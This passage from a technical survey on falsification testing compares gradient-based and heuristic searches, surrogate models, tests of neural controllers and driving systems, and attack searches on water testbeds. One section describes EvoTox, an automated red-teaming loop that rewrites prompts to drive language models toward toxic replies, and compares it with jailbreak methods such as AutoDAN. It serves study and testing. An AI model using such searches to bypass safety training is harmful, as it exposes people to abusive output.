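Large input spaces should favour gradients, because one backward pass can provide thousands of derivatives. Andelfinger tested this by simulating 2,500 cars on a grid of 50 by 50 intersections. Each intersection had one adjustable number, the timing of its lights, and the aim was to maximise the total distance the cars travelled. The results carry over only partly to falsification, because total distance is not a safety limit and a total is smoother than a margin set by the worst moment.

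Traffic lights and lane changes are sudden, and an "if" in the code has no useful derivative. Andelfinger replaced such choices with a blend. Where the original code gives c if a condition holds and d if it does not, the new code gives

z × c + (1 − z) × d

where z rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. A steep rise is accurate but leaves almost no gradient away from the threshold, while a gentle one distorts the simulation. Making the whole simulation differentiable was so slow that he applied this only to the lights and the cars' forward motion. His gradients therefore ignore the possibility that a new light timing makes a car change lanes. He also had to cap each derivative at 10 in either direction, so that a few huge values would not dominate.

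With a 20-second light cycle, the gradient methods clearly outperformed the other methods, even though they completed only about 4,000 batches of runs in 72 hours, compared with about 64,000 for the others. When Andelfinger ran the best settings in the original simulator, the cars covered 3,375 km with the gradient method's timings and 3,175 km with those from an evolutionary method. The smoothed simulator had predicted 3,467 km for the gradient method, so it overstated that method's gain.

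With a 40-second cycle, the evolutionary method performed better. Andelfinger thinks this is probably because a longer cycle more often produces very small gradients. When he enlarged the grid to 100 by 100 intersections, with 10,000 timings to set, the gradient methods performed much better with both cycle lengths.

In another test, a neural network with 91,585 weights controlled the lights on a small grid. The gradient-free methods led for roughly the first 12 hours, but after 120 hours the best gradient method had reached 47.8 km and the best gradient-free method 31.3 km. On an epidemic model, two evolutionary methods assigned the wrong state to 0.7% and 1.1% of the simulated people, somewhat better than the gradient methods' rate of about 2%. A large input space helps gradient methods, but the quality of the gradients also matters.

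### Attacks that use only scores

Attacks that use only the scores a classifier returns fall between the two approaches. Some estimate a gradient from many queries, and others are heuristic searches much like those used in falsification. The Square attack, for example, changes randomly placed square patches of an image and keeps a change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, as a hill climb would.

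Researchers often run both kinds of attack on the same classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the standard test suite AutoAttack as containing two versions of projected gradient descent, FAB, and Square. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB because it posed no threat to the classifiers in the study, but keeps Square and the two gradient attacks. Square helps detect hidden gradients. If it fools a classifier on images where projected gradient descent failed, the gradients are probably misleading.

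Access to gradients is a real advantage when the gradients are sound. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attack. It labelled 46% of the images correctly under their strongest gradient attack, and more than 64% under attacks without access to the network. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the figures were 89% and 95%.

Djilani and colleagues tested 13 attacks that work without the target's gradients on classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Some used the target's output scores, and others, called transfer attacks, computed gradients on a substitute classifier and tried the resulting images on the target. Most had little success even when the target had only simple training against adversarial examples. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87% to 2%. Classifiers that withstood gradient attacks generally withstood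 these attacks too.

That last result may not apply to control systems. An attack on a photograph makes tiny changes and needs no mode switches. A gradient search on a controller could stay in one mode and miss a fault in another that random testing might find.

Using a substitute trained to resist attacks raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points on average.

### Gradients of a learned model

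A tester can get gradients for a black-box system by training a differentiable surrogate on the system's runs. The simplest version is NNFal, the neural-network variant of FlexiFal. Kundu and colleagues tried four attacks from classifier research to search the surrogate network for violations, and projected gradient descent was the fastest.

NNFal found violations for 14 of 37 requirements, while FlexiFal's gradient-free variant, which uses decision trees, found them for 33. Part of the gap arises because NNFal handles only requirements that the system never enter an unsafe region, which rules out 13 of the 37. On the other 24, NNFal found violations for 14 and the decision-tree variant for 23.

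The successful attacks were sometimes very fast. On AT1, projected gradient descent took about a tenth of a second on the network, and checking the resulting inputs on the real model took 72 seconds. It succeeded in only one of ten searches, but the decision trees succeeded in none. On a model of two water tanks, one attack took almost 1,000 seconds, while the decision trees took under two. The attack times exclude the hours spent training the network, whereas the decision trees' times include their training. A trained network's gradient is easy to compute, but it leads to a real fault only where the network is accurate.

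*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes a more elaborate tool, FalConN, which needs far fewer runs. It repeats these steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict how fast the system's state changes, given the current state and input.
2. Find a short formula that closely matches the network.
3. Use exact derivatives of the formula and a smooth margin to search for the input signal with the lowest margin.
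4. Run the real system on that signal. If it passes, add the run to the data and start again.

A standard solver can handle the formula much more easily than the network, which makes the third step practical. The smoothing is heavy, with k = 2. For a requirement checked at 181 moments, the smooth minimum can be off by about 2.6, which is more than the range of positions the magnet in the experiment was told to take, so only the exact margin of the real run is reliable.

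The experiment used the competition's magnet controlled by a neural network. Each FalConN search was limited to ten runs. The table compares its results with those published for FReaK, which also fits a model to its runs but uses no gradients. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of runs in those searches.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free-form inputs | FReaK, step-shaped inputs |
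|---|---|---|---|
| Position, stricter | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) |
| Position, looser | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |
| NNx | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

The result on the looser position requirement is the most impressive, since most tools rarely or never broke it. ForeSee, a heuristic search on the real system, broke it in six of ten searches and needed 963.7 runs on average. On NNx, FalConN failed in four searches, but each failure used at most about ten runs. Including those runs, it needed roughly 11 or 12 per counterexample, far fewer than FReaK. However, NNx is a poor test of gradient-based search because a small language model broke it on the first run of every search.

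FalConN could vary the input freely within its range, so comparing it with FReaK's results on step-shaped inputs is unfair to FReaK. Free-form inputs give a fairer comparison, and with those FReaK was slightly ahead on the stricter position requirement. FalConN's count is also conservative in one respect. If its solver had not finished properly but the real system still violated the requirement, the search treated the violation as a fluke and continued, although an engineer would have kept the counterexample.

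All three requirements concern the same magnet, which was chosen because it was the only system in the competition with several requirements and no mode switches or mixture of discrete and continuous states. Extending the method to systems with these features is future work. The results therefore show how well gradients can work on a smooth system, but not whether they would help on the car with the automatic transmission.

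### When to use which

The number of inputs is a good first guide to choosing between finite differences and automatic differentiation. In the traffic experiment, a run with automatic differentiation took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. Finite differences need one more run than there are inputs, so at that ratio they are faster for up to 14 inputs, and automatic differentiation is faster from 16. An engineer using the ten-number encoding for AT1 would gain little from rewriting the simulator to make it differentiable. With thousands of inputs, finite differences are impractical, and a differentiable simulator can be worth the effort even if it is slow.

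Gradients are also useful when a heuristic search has stalled close to the limit, as on the steam condenser. The tester needs a model that can supply derivatives or linear approximations, and the violation must be reachable through small changes that keep the modes in the same order. The tester can check whether the derivatives are correct by comparing a few of them with finite differences. If they are correct but almost zero, a smoother margin may help.

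Heuristic search is a better choice than gradient-based search for compiled programs, physical machines, and requirements about gears. It is also better at finding a violation in another mode of the system, because it can make large jumps between inputs.

When runs are slow and the system behaves smoothly, a learned model of the system can provide gradients without access to its code. For a system with a few mode switches, the evidence favours starting with a wide search and adding gradient descent when that search stalls. If descent also stalls, the next step should be a large change to the input, since the system may need to go through its modes in a different order to violate the limit.

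## Tests of neural controllers, driving systems and a water plant

Most systems in the competition have conventional controllers, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Many newer machines use a neural network that learned to control them by trial and error. A black-box search works the same way on both, but a neural controller may fail on different inputs and usually takes longer to run.

### Conventional and neural controllers compared

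Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) introduced the first public benchmark of systems with neural controllers in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. They took nine industrial models and trained one or more neural networks to replace each built-in controller. Each system had a hard safety limit. In the cruise control system, for example, the search varied the acceleration of the car in front, and the car behind had to keep a safe distance for 50 seconds.

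Four algorithms searched for violations: Global Nelder-Mead, which adds a wider search to ordinary Nelder-Mead; CMA-ES; simulated annealing; and SOAR, a form of Bayesian optimisation with restarts. There were 30 searches per system, each with up to 300 runs. The table shows how many of the 30 searches found a violation for some of the 32 combinations of system and controller. The names in brackets are methods for training the network.

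| System and controller | Global Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, neural (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, neural (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, neural (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steam condenser, neural (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

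Each of the four algorithms failed to falsify at least one system that another could. Global Nelder-Mead's only clear failure was on the fuel control system with its conventional controller, so all the clear failures on neural controllers came from the other three algorithms.

Song and colleagues write that this result proves the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all searches that never repeat an input do equally well on average over every possible score function. For example, suppose a system has three possible inputs and each either passes or fails, which gives eight possible systems. In any order of testing, the first test finds a failure in four of the eight, the second finds the first failure in two more, the third in one more, and the last system has no fault. Choosing the next input based on earlier results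 doesn't help, because across all eight systems a pass on one input gives no information about the others.

Methods that did well on one system in the benchmark did badly on another, which illustrates the theorem but cannot prove it. The theorem is a mathematical statement about all possible score functions, and the benchmark has only 32 examples. The theorem would still hold if one algorithm had won on all of them. In real systems, similar inputs often have similar margins, and an algorithm that exploits this can do better than its rivals on most systems that engineers care about. Some of the misses may also be due to chance or poor settings.

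Song and colleagues also conclude that existing searches are not effective enough on neural controllers, though the evidence is mixed. None of the four algorithms made any of the three neural controllers for the steam condenser fail, but nobody knows whether those controllers can fail. The conventional controller failed on the first run of every search.

Combining controllers can introduce new weaknesses, so a tester has to search the combined system separately. One version of the fuel control chose at random, every second, between the conventional controller and a neural one. Global Nelder-Mead found a violation of the safety limit in 29 of 30 searches and CMA-ES in all 30, although neither algorithm had found one when the conventional controller ran alone. No algorithm found a violation in a version that averaged the two controllers' outputs.

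### A short program in place of the network

Shi and colleagues used Ψ-TaLiRo to test a simulated self-driving car, and running the neural controller took 79% of the time. The controller receives the car's heading relative to the road and its distance from the centre line, and returns a steering command. For 200 time steps, the heading must stay within 90 degrees of the road's direction and the distance must stay below 2 metres.

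Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network during the search with a much simpler program. For this car, the program is a single formula:

steering = 0.207 × heading − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

To find the three numbers, Synthify repeatedly adds random noise to them, compares the resulting commands with the network's, and adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer. It then tests the car as follows:

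1. Split the requirement into parts, such as separate limits for drifting left and drifting right, and pick one part.
2. Use simulated annealing to look for an input that violates this part when the program steers.
3. Run that input again with the real network steering. If the car still violates the requirement, report a counterexample.
4. If it does not, adjust the program to match the network better on that input, and continue searching.

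The plant itself stays the same throughout, whereas ARIsTEO and the FlexiFal tool of Kundu and colleagues replace the whole system.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight systems, including a quadcopter, a lane-keeping car and lines of four and eight cars. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Average over eight systems | Ψ-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
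| Successful searches out of 50 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in ten minutes | 42.2 | 330.2 |
| Parts of the requirement violated | 35.3% | 83.9% |

On three of the systems, Synthify always found a violation and Ψ-TaLiRo never did. Without the stand-in program, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7%, and 50 searches took 781 seconds instead of 97. The stand-in's speed explains the time saved but not the higher success rate, since both versions made 50 searches. The success rate may be higher because the stand-in controls the system less well than the network does, which would make it easier to find inputs that push the system over the limit. Many of those inputs also cause violations when the network is in control.

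The program does not have to match the network closely, and similar outputs are a poor guide to whether a violation will carry over. On a system with an oscillator and a filter, the program's output differed from the network's by an average of 40% of the range, yet the search produced no false counterexamples. On the quadcopter, the difference was only 10%, but 50 searches produced about six false counterexamples.

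Splitting the requirement made the violations more varied. Without this step, Synthify still succeeded in every search but violated only 46% of the parts, because it kept returning to the easiest ones. Synthify chooses a part at random 90% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the lowest margin so far. Shi and colleagues chose 90% after trying 11 settings on the same eight systems. In that trial, Synthify violated 93.3% of the parts with this setting and 83.3% when it always chose at random. In the main experiment, it violated only 83.9% with the same setting, so the preference for low margins may add little.

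The perfect success rate is also partly due to the choice of systems. Shi and colleagues left out seven of the 15 systems in the original collection because earlier experiments had found no violations in them. The tests therefore measured how quickly Synthify finds faults that other methods had already shown to exist, but not how well it would do on a controller whose faults are very rare. The formula needs a short list of numbers as input, so the method does not yet work for controllers that steer from camera images.

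Without the network to run, Synthify spent two-thirds of its time simulating the plant. *DreamTest* (2026) instead uses a learned world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings change after each action, as its surrogate. It tests agents trained by reinforcement learning in three environments: parking, a walking humanoid and DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car. With a single surrogate, its best searches found an average of 10.2 new failures in parking, 12.7 in the humanoid and 7.7 in DonkeyCar, compared with 5.4, 10.8 and 6.3 for the strongest competing methods. The advantage is clearest in parking, as several comparisons in the other two environments were not statistically significant. The best search algorithm again depended on the system. Local search did best in parking, and simply ranking candidates by predicted risk did best in DonkeyCar.

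Training a surrogate takes real runs, so it helps to reuse one surrogate for several tests. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) investigates whether a surrogate trained on one standard flight layout can predict a drone's safety on other parts of a mission without retraining. This could work because a drone passing an obstacle while flying east faces much the same problem as one flying north, rotated by 90 degrees.

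### A malicious driver in front

In driving tests, the search often controls another road user. D4+, the method of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, puts a malicious driver at the head of a line of four cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The three cars behind use adaptive cruise control to keep a fixed distance. The attacker wants two of them to collide but does not want to be hit. The margin of a run is therefore the larger of

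- the smallest gap between any two followers, minus the safe gap
- the safe gap, minus the smallest gap behind the attacker

It is negative only if the followers come too close to each other and the attacker stays clear.

The input is a number set every six seconds, from -1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and a smooth pchip curve connects successive values. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tried following distances from 3 to 15 metres and speeds of 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, with 100 runs for each combination. They compared Bayesian optimisation with the cross-entropy method, which adapts a sampling distribution much as CMA-ES does.

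| Starting condition | Successful attacks, Bayesian optimisation | Successful attacks, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Cars already at speed | 1,840 | 869 |

These counts overstate the variety of the faults because the search continued after the first crash and Bayesian optimisation tends to stay near inputs that have worked. When Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues grouped the successful inputs for two of the settings, they found only two or three patterns in each, mostly alternating between hard acceleration and braking. Cross-entropy needs many samples to shape its distribution, so a limit of 100 runs also puts it at a disadvantage.

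In an earlier version of the attack, the driver had to follow a fixed pattern. In all 300 Bayesian optimisation runs with one such pattern at distances of 2 to 4 metres, the attacker was hit, so none counted as a success. With free-form inputs, most successful attacks occurred at 7 to 9 metres. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that cruise controls keep at least 11 metres, where attacks rarely succeeded, particularly at lower speeds.

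All these distances are very short. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 11 metres in about half a second, while drivers commonly learn to leave a gap of two seconds, or 40 metres. The results apply to tightly packed lines of cars that use a simple cruise control and cannot change lanes. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues leave tests of complete self-driving software, such as Baidu's Apollo, to future work.

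### Realistic scenarios and avoidable crashes

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests Apollo with a two-stage search, first for conflicts between road users and then for collisions. To measure what the first stage contributes, it compares changes aimed at creating conflicts with random changes to the scenario. It also compares the two-stage search with Legend, a tool that starts from accident reports, which keeps scenarios close to events that have happened. The two-stage search starts from random scenarios, so it can reach situations that no report describes, but with less assurance that they would occur on a road.

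Testers can also build realism into the encoding. In D4+, the attacker cannot reverse, and the smooth curve prevents abrupt changes that would look suspicious. Language models can also propose plausible traffic, because their training data includes many descriptions of it. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, driving tools of this kind typically use broad descriptions of a scenario and a pass-or-fail result instead of a margin.

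A realistic scenario may still leave the tested car no way out. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. It needs

15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres

to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a lorry pulls out and stops 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash, and unless the car could have swerved, the crash reveals no fault in its controller. A search that scores only the distance to a collision will readily find such cases because they are the easiest to produce. Testers therefore have to filter them out or make avoidability part of the score.

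*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models as student and teacher to generate scenarios in CARLA, and labels each collision as avoidable or not. It tests CARLA's built-in autopilot and TraverseV4, a learned driving controller. ChatScene is an earlier scenario generator.

| Generator and tested driver | Collisions labelled avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene, autopilot | 23.6% | 12.4 |
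| *Teach-to-Crash*, autopilot | 39.8% | 36.7 |
| *Teach-to-Crash*, learned controller | 84.1% | 61.8 |

The two columns together imply that the autopilot collided in about 92 of every 100 scenarios but could have avoided only about 37 of those collisions. The learned controller collided in about 74 of every 100 scenarios and could have avoided about 62 of those collisions. A tester who counted all collisions would have judged the autopilot the worse driver, even though the learned controller had more collisions that it could have avoided.

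The avoidability label is an estimate that depends on the tester's assumptions about braking, swerving and reaction time. The autopilot results varied widely, averaging 39.8% with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. An avoidable crash may still come from an unlikely scenario, so testers need to check avoidability and realism separately.

### Two water testbeds

Chen and colleagues ran their search on physical equipment, which avoids the gap between simulator and reality. They wanted to produce a set of attacks for testing a plant's defences, which otherwise takes experts a long time. Their two research testbeds are a working treatment plant that produces five gallons of drinking water a minute and a scaled-down version of a city's distribution network. The limits are the safe ranges for flow, pressure and tank-level sensors, plus the supply to each of six customers.

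The search chose settings for the treatment plant's pumps and valves. There are about 67 million possible combinations, and trying one can take minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on several days of records from normal operation. It predicts the sensor readings a short time ahead from the current readings and a proposed combination of settings. The team gave the search ten seconds to find the combination with the most dangerous predicted readings, then applied that combination to the plant. If the readings stopped moving towards the limit, the search ran again. Each attempt lasted up to 20 minutes, and the team made ten attempts for almost every target and version of the method.

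The full method reached 27 different unsafe states, including six that an expert-written set of attacks did not cover. The predictor contributed more than the search algorithm. Random settings reached nine of the 27 states without a predictor, and 21 with a predictor to choose among the settings. Only a genetic algorithm found the remaining six, which were the cut-offs of a single customer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method without a predictor, which tried only ten combinations of settings, each for 20 minutes.

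The search also tested the treatment plant's monitor, which checks whether sensor readings and equipment settings are consistent with each other and with the physics of the process. When all the monitor's checks were on, the search never reached an unsafe state undetected. When only the physical checks were on, it did so twice, so those checks are not enough by themselves.

Some tank levels approached their limits but never crossed them. Chen and colleagues suspect the predictor was less accurate near the limits because its training data came only from normal operation, when tanks are rarely almost empty or full. Physical tests also take a long time to reset, and one tank refilled so slowly that the team could repeat its experiment with only one version of the method. City plants are larger than the one tested, and the tests assume an attacker who already controls the plant's internal network.

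### Language models and a learned judge

The same loop can test a language model. The input is a prompt, the output is the reply, and the score measures how harmful the reply is. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, built a tool called EvoTox to see how far natural-sounding prompts can push a model towards toxic replies, such as insults or threats. It works as follows:

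1. Start from a question in a public safety dataset.
2. Have a second language model rewrite the question in five ways.
3. Send each version to the model under test, and have a classifier score the replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity.
4. Continue with the highest-scoring version, unless the previous question scored higher than all five.

Ten rounds make 50 tests. Corbo and colleagues repeated each search 100 times on four models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025. EvoTox reached significantly higher toxicity scores than random questions from the same dataset, curated lists of harmful requests and known jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety training. Adding the history of earlier rewrites to the second model's instructions usually made the search worse, perhaps because the longer instructions distracted that model.

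The ranking of methods depended on the score used. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, got the fewest refusals, but its replies scored much lower for toxicity.

EvoTox's classifier, Perspective, predicts how people would perceive a text. Its score has no natural limit that separates safe from unsafe, whereas a speed limit of 120 has a clear meaning and can be checked with an accurate speedometer. In preliminary tests, the average score levelled off at about 0.35. But when 30 psychologists and psychotherapists rated a sample of replies from 1 to 5, those from the final round averaged 4.5, between "very" and "extremely" toxic, while replies to the original questions averaged 1.6. A tester who set the limit at 0.5 might have passed many replies that the experts considered severe.

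A search can also exploit a learned classifier's errors. EvoTox looks for replies that the classifier scores as highly toxic, and these can include harmless replies that it misjudges. Human ratings are therefore a necessary check. Here they support the classifier, but they cover only 60 replies, and the raters were all Western European and agreed moderately with each other. Engineers can check a faulty speed sensor against a more accurate instrument, but toxicity can be checked only against people's judgment, which differs between individuals and cultures.

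The replies are also partly random, so the same prompt may get a toxic reply once and a harmless one the next. Keeping the highest score from each round therefore favours prompts that scored high by chance. A tester should send the final prompt many times and report how often the reply is toxic, whereas one repeat is enough to confirm a counterexample in a deterministic simulator.

The classifier that scores the replies can also change or disappear. If a company retrains it, the same reply may get a different score. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the EvoTox searches with the original classifier.

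## What a search that finds no fault shows

A search that finds no fault shows that the inputs it ran met the requirement in the simulator. It does not show that all the other inputs would pass or that the real machine behaves like the simulator, and a tester would need to know both to conclude that the system is safe.

### Where a fault can remain

A search may find no fault because its encoding cannot represent the inputs that cause one. Suppose a tester of the four-step system tries only straight ramps that start at 0 and end at e, so the inputs are 0, e/3, 2e/3 and e. The output peaks at about 0.71e, and e cannot exceed 1, so no ramp breaks the limit of 0.9. The tester could run every possible ramp without learning that a constant input of 1 fails. Restricting the inputs to smooth curves had much the same effect on AT51, the requirement about first gear.

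Even if the encoding includes inputs that trigger the fault, the search may never try them, either by chance or because of a misleading score, as when the hill climb stopped at (1, 1, 0, 0). The real machine may also have a fault that the simulator lacks.

A search that finds one fault can still miss others, because it usually stops at the first counterexample. Suppose 5% of inputs trigger one fault and 0.01% trigger another. In random testing, the first failure will come from the common fault 99.8% of the time. To find the rare fault, the tester has to repair the common one and search again, or keep searching after the first failure.

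### How often random testing misses

In the four-step system, a violation requires u(0) above 0.4, u(1) above 0.7, u(2) above 0.85 and u(3) above 0.925. These ranges form a box with a volume of

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.075 = 0.002025

The violating inputs fill the corner of the box nearest (1, 1, 1, 1), which is exactly 1/24 of its volume. That gives 0.000084375, the failing fraction from the first section. The chance that 1,500 random tests all pass is

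(1 − 0.000084375)^1500 ≈ 0.88

so a random search with the competition's budget finds the fault only about 12% of the time.

The failing fraction depends on the encoding as well as the system. If one number sets all four inputs, every value above 0.96 fails, which is 4% of the range. With two numbers, each held for two steps, the failing fraction is 0.5%. A tester who tries constant inputs first would almost certainly find this fault within 1,500 runs, but constant inputs would miss any fault that appears only when the input changes.

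### What a run of passes rules out

Random tests do allow a conclusion about how common failures are. If the failing fraction is p, the chance that N independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. If the failing fraction were larger than 3/N, N passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Testers therefore say with 95% confidence that the fraction is at most 3/N.

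After 1,500 passes, the upper bound on the fraction of inputs that fail is 0.2%. This bound holds for the four-step system, which is faulty, but it is 24 times the actual fraction. A tester would need about 35,500 passes to bring the bound down to the actual fraction, and three million to show that fewer than one input in a million fails. Three million passes would take five weeks at one second per run.

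The bound stays above zero no matter how many tests pass. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that it is easy to write a small program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach. If a program fails on just one of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, a billion random tests will miss the fault about 79% of the time.

### Why the bound does not apply to guided searches

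The 3/N bound assumes that each test is an independent draw from the whole input space. A guided search breaks this assumption because it picks each input based on earlier results. A tester could repeat the hill climb that stalls at (1, 1, 0, 0) until it had produced 1,500 passes, and would get the same passes even if 5% of the inputs elsewhere failed.

The problem also arises in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Fuzzers often keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and modify them further. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the effect adaptive bias. The chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign, so statistics that assume a constant chance give wrong answers. The paper proposes estimators that allow for this. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats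 testing as a process of discovering new program behaviours, the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. It still recommends checking how well such estimates perform for each search technique. A falsification search can also be biased the other way, because it becomes less likely to find a fault if it narrows in on a harmless local minimum.

A search that finds no fault is evidence that the system has none, and the tester can judge the strength of that evidence from how often the method has found known faults. Suppose half of a company's new controllers have a fault, and the search finds it in 90% of the faulty ones. After one failed search, the chance that a controller is faulty falls from 50% to about 9%. If the search misses faults purely by chance, a second failed search lowers this to about 1%. But if it misses 10% of faults because its encoding cannot express the inputs that trigger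 them, repeating it leaves the figure at 9%. The tester would then learn more from a different encoding or search method than from another repeat. The detection rate must come from similar systems, and few companies have such a record.

### Failing inputs and failures in use

The failing fraction gives every input the same weight, but inputs in actual use are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose operators of the four-step system choose one level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and hold it for the whole run. They will break the limit in 4% of runs, about 474 times as often as the failing fraction of the four-number space would imply. If they never choose a level above 0.9, the output cannot exceed 0.84375, so they will never break the limit.

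The figure 3/N bounds the chance of failure in use only if the tester draws the test inputs from the conditions of use. For a car, this requires a realistic model of how people drive, including how each pedal movement depends on the one before. The bound does not apply to a deliberate attacker, who would choose the inputs that ordinary drivers avoid.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised something. It measures the variety of the tests, although Dang presents it as a way to quantify a system's degree of correctness when testing finds no bug.

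Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests fill the input space. For a given box, it compares the share of tests inside with the box's share of the volume. If a box takes up a quarter of the space and contains two of seven tests, the difference is 2/7 − 1/4, or about 0.036. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all boxes that start at the lowest corner of the space, so a low value means an even spread. Dang gives values of 0.048 and 0.05 for two sets of 100 points from formulas designed to spread points evenly, and 0.1 for 100 points from an ordinary random-number generator. A set with a discrepancy of 0.05 can still have no tests in a box that takes up almost 5% of the space, and the failing region of the four-step system is about 600 times smaller than that.

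A simpler measure divides the input space into cells and counts those that contain a test. With ten numbers per input and ten intervals per number, there are ten billion cells, and 1,500 tests can occupy at most 0.000015% of them. One version divides the logarithm of the number of occupied cells by the logarithm of the total number, which makes results easier to compare. It would give these tests a coverage of 32%, which a reader could easily take to mean that they cover about a third of the space.

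State coverage measures how many of the system's states the tests have reached. Suppose a tester splits the range of x in the four-step system into ten bands from 0 to 1, and the tests reach every band except 0.9 to 1. Coverage is then 90% whether or not the system is safe. If the designer has capped the inputs at 0.95, x can't reach the last band and the system is safe. Without the cap, x can reach that band, which contains every violation.

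Code coverage counts the lines or branches that tests have run. The four-step system is one line of arithmetic with no branches, so a single run with a constant input of 0.5 achieves full coverage and passes. Code coverage is more useful for controllers with many operating modes, because it shows when the tests have missed a mode. In *Search Based Testing for Code Coverage and Falsification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Thibeault, Khandait and colleagues (2023) turn coverage into a score that a search can optimize alongside the safety margin. Their method covered operating modes more efficiently than uniform random testing. It also found better counterexamples when the violating inputs belonged to a small subset of the system's states.

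Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks. It counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Suppose a controller brakes wrongly only when two particular neurons are active together. Two tests that each activate one of them would cover both neurons without triggering the fault. A tester could count combinations of neurons instead, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns.

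Dang's experiments give some evidence on whether seeking coverage helps find faults. They compare CMA-ES alone, random sampling that never tests the same grid cell twice, and a combined method that uses coverage and the margin to choose starting points for CMA-ES. The table shows how many searches out of four succeeded.

| Model | Grid-based random sampling | CMA-ES alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
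| Engine fuel control | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Automatic transmission | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Sampling only for new cells did worst on the transmission, so coverage helped mainly in combination with the margin. On a third model, from industry, the combined method succeeded in three of four searches with one grid and one of four with another. Uniform random sampling also succeeded in three of four. These results are weak because there were only four searches per method. They also concern how quickly a search finds a known fault, and don't show whether a well-covered system that has passed every test is safe.

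### Part-X: mapping the unsafe inputs

When most falsification tools find no failing input, they return only the input that came closest to failing. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a search that can quantify the certainty that no failing input exists. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) aims to estimate how much of the input space is unsafe, and where. Both methods rely on fitted models of the margin to the safety limit.

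Part-X starts with the whole input space as one region and works as follows:

1. Run some evenly spread tests in the region, then more that Bayesian optimisation chooses in search of low margins.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the margins in this region only.
3. Use it to estimate the lowest and highest plausible margins anywhere in the region.
4. If the lowest is positive, label the region safe. If the highest is negative, label it unsafe. Otherwise, cut it in two along a randomly chosen input and repeat the steps on each half.

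Suppose the lowest predicted margin in a region is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the 95% level, the lowest plausible margin is 0.3 − 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.1, and Part-X classifies the region as safe. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the lowest plausible margin would be about −0.09, and Part-X would divide the region further.

Part-X continues to run a few tests in labelled regions, mostly where a violation is most likely according to the model, and removes a label if new results contradict it. It stops when the budget runs out or when every region is either labelled or too small to divide. Because each region has its own model, Part-X handles jumps in the margin much as TuRBO does.

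Part-X estimates the failing fraction by adding up the volume where, according to its models, a violation is plausible. Repeating the whole procedure gives an interval for that fraction. On a standard two-dimensional test function in a square with an area of 100, Part-X estimated the failing area at about 17.7, while a large random sample gave 17.0. The difference was small, but much larger than the variation between repeated Part-X searches. An interval based on that variation doesn't account for any error that all the searches share.

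Pedrielli and colleagues also tested a simulated F-16 with an automatic system that must keep it above the ground for 15 seconds. The inputs were the aircraft's three starting angles. The table shows how many of 50 searches found a crash from different starting altitudes. Each Part-X search had up to 5,000 runs, while the published figures imply about 150,000 for each random search.

| Starting altitude in feet | Part-X | Random sampling | Part-X interval for the failing fraction |
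|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 0.000671 to 0.000702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0 to 0.000012 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.0000093 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.0000088 |

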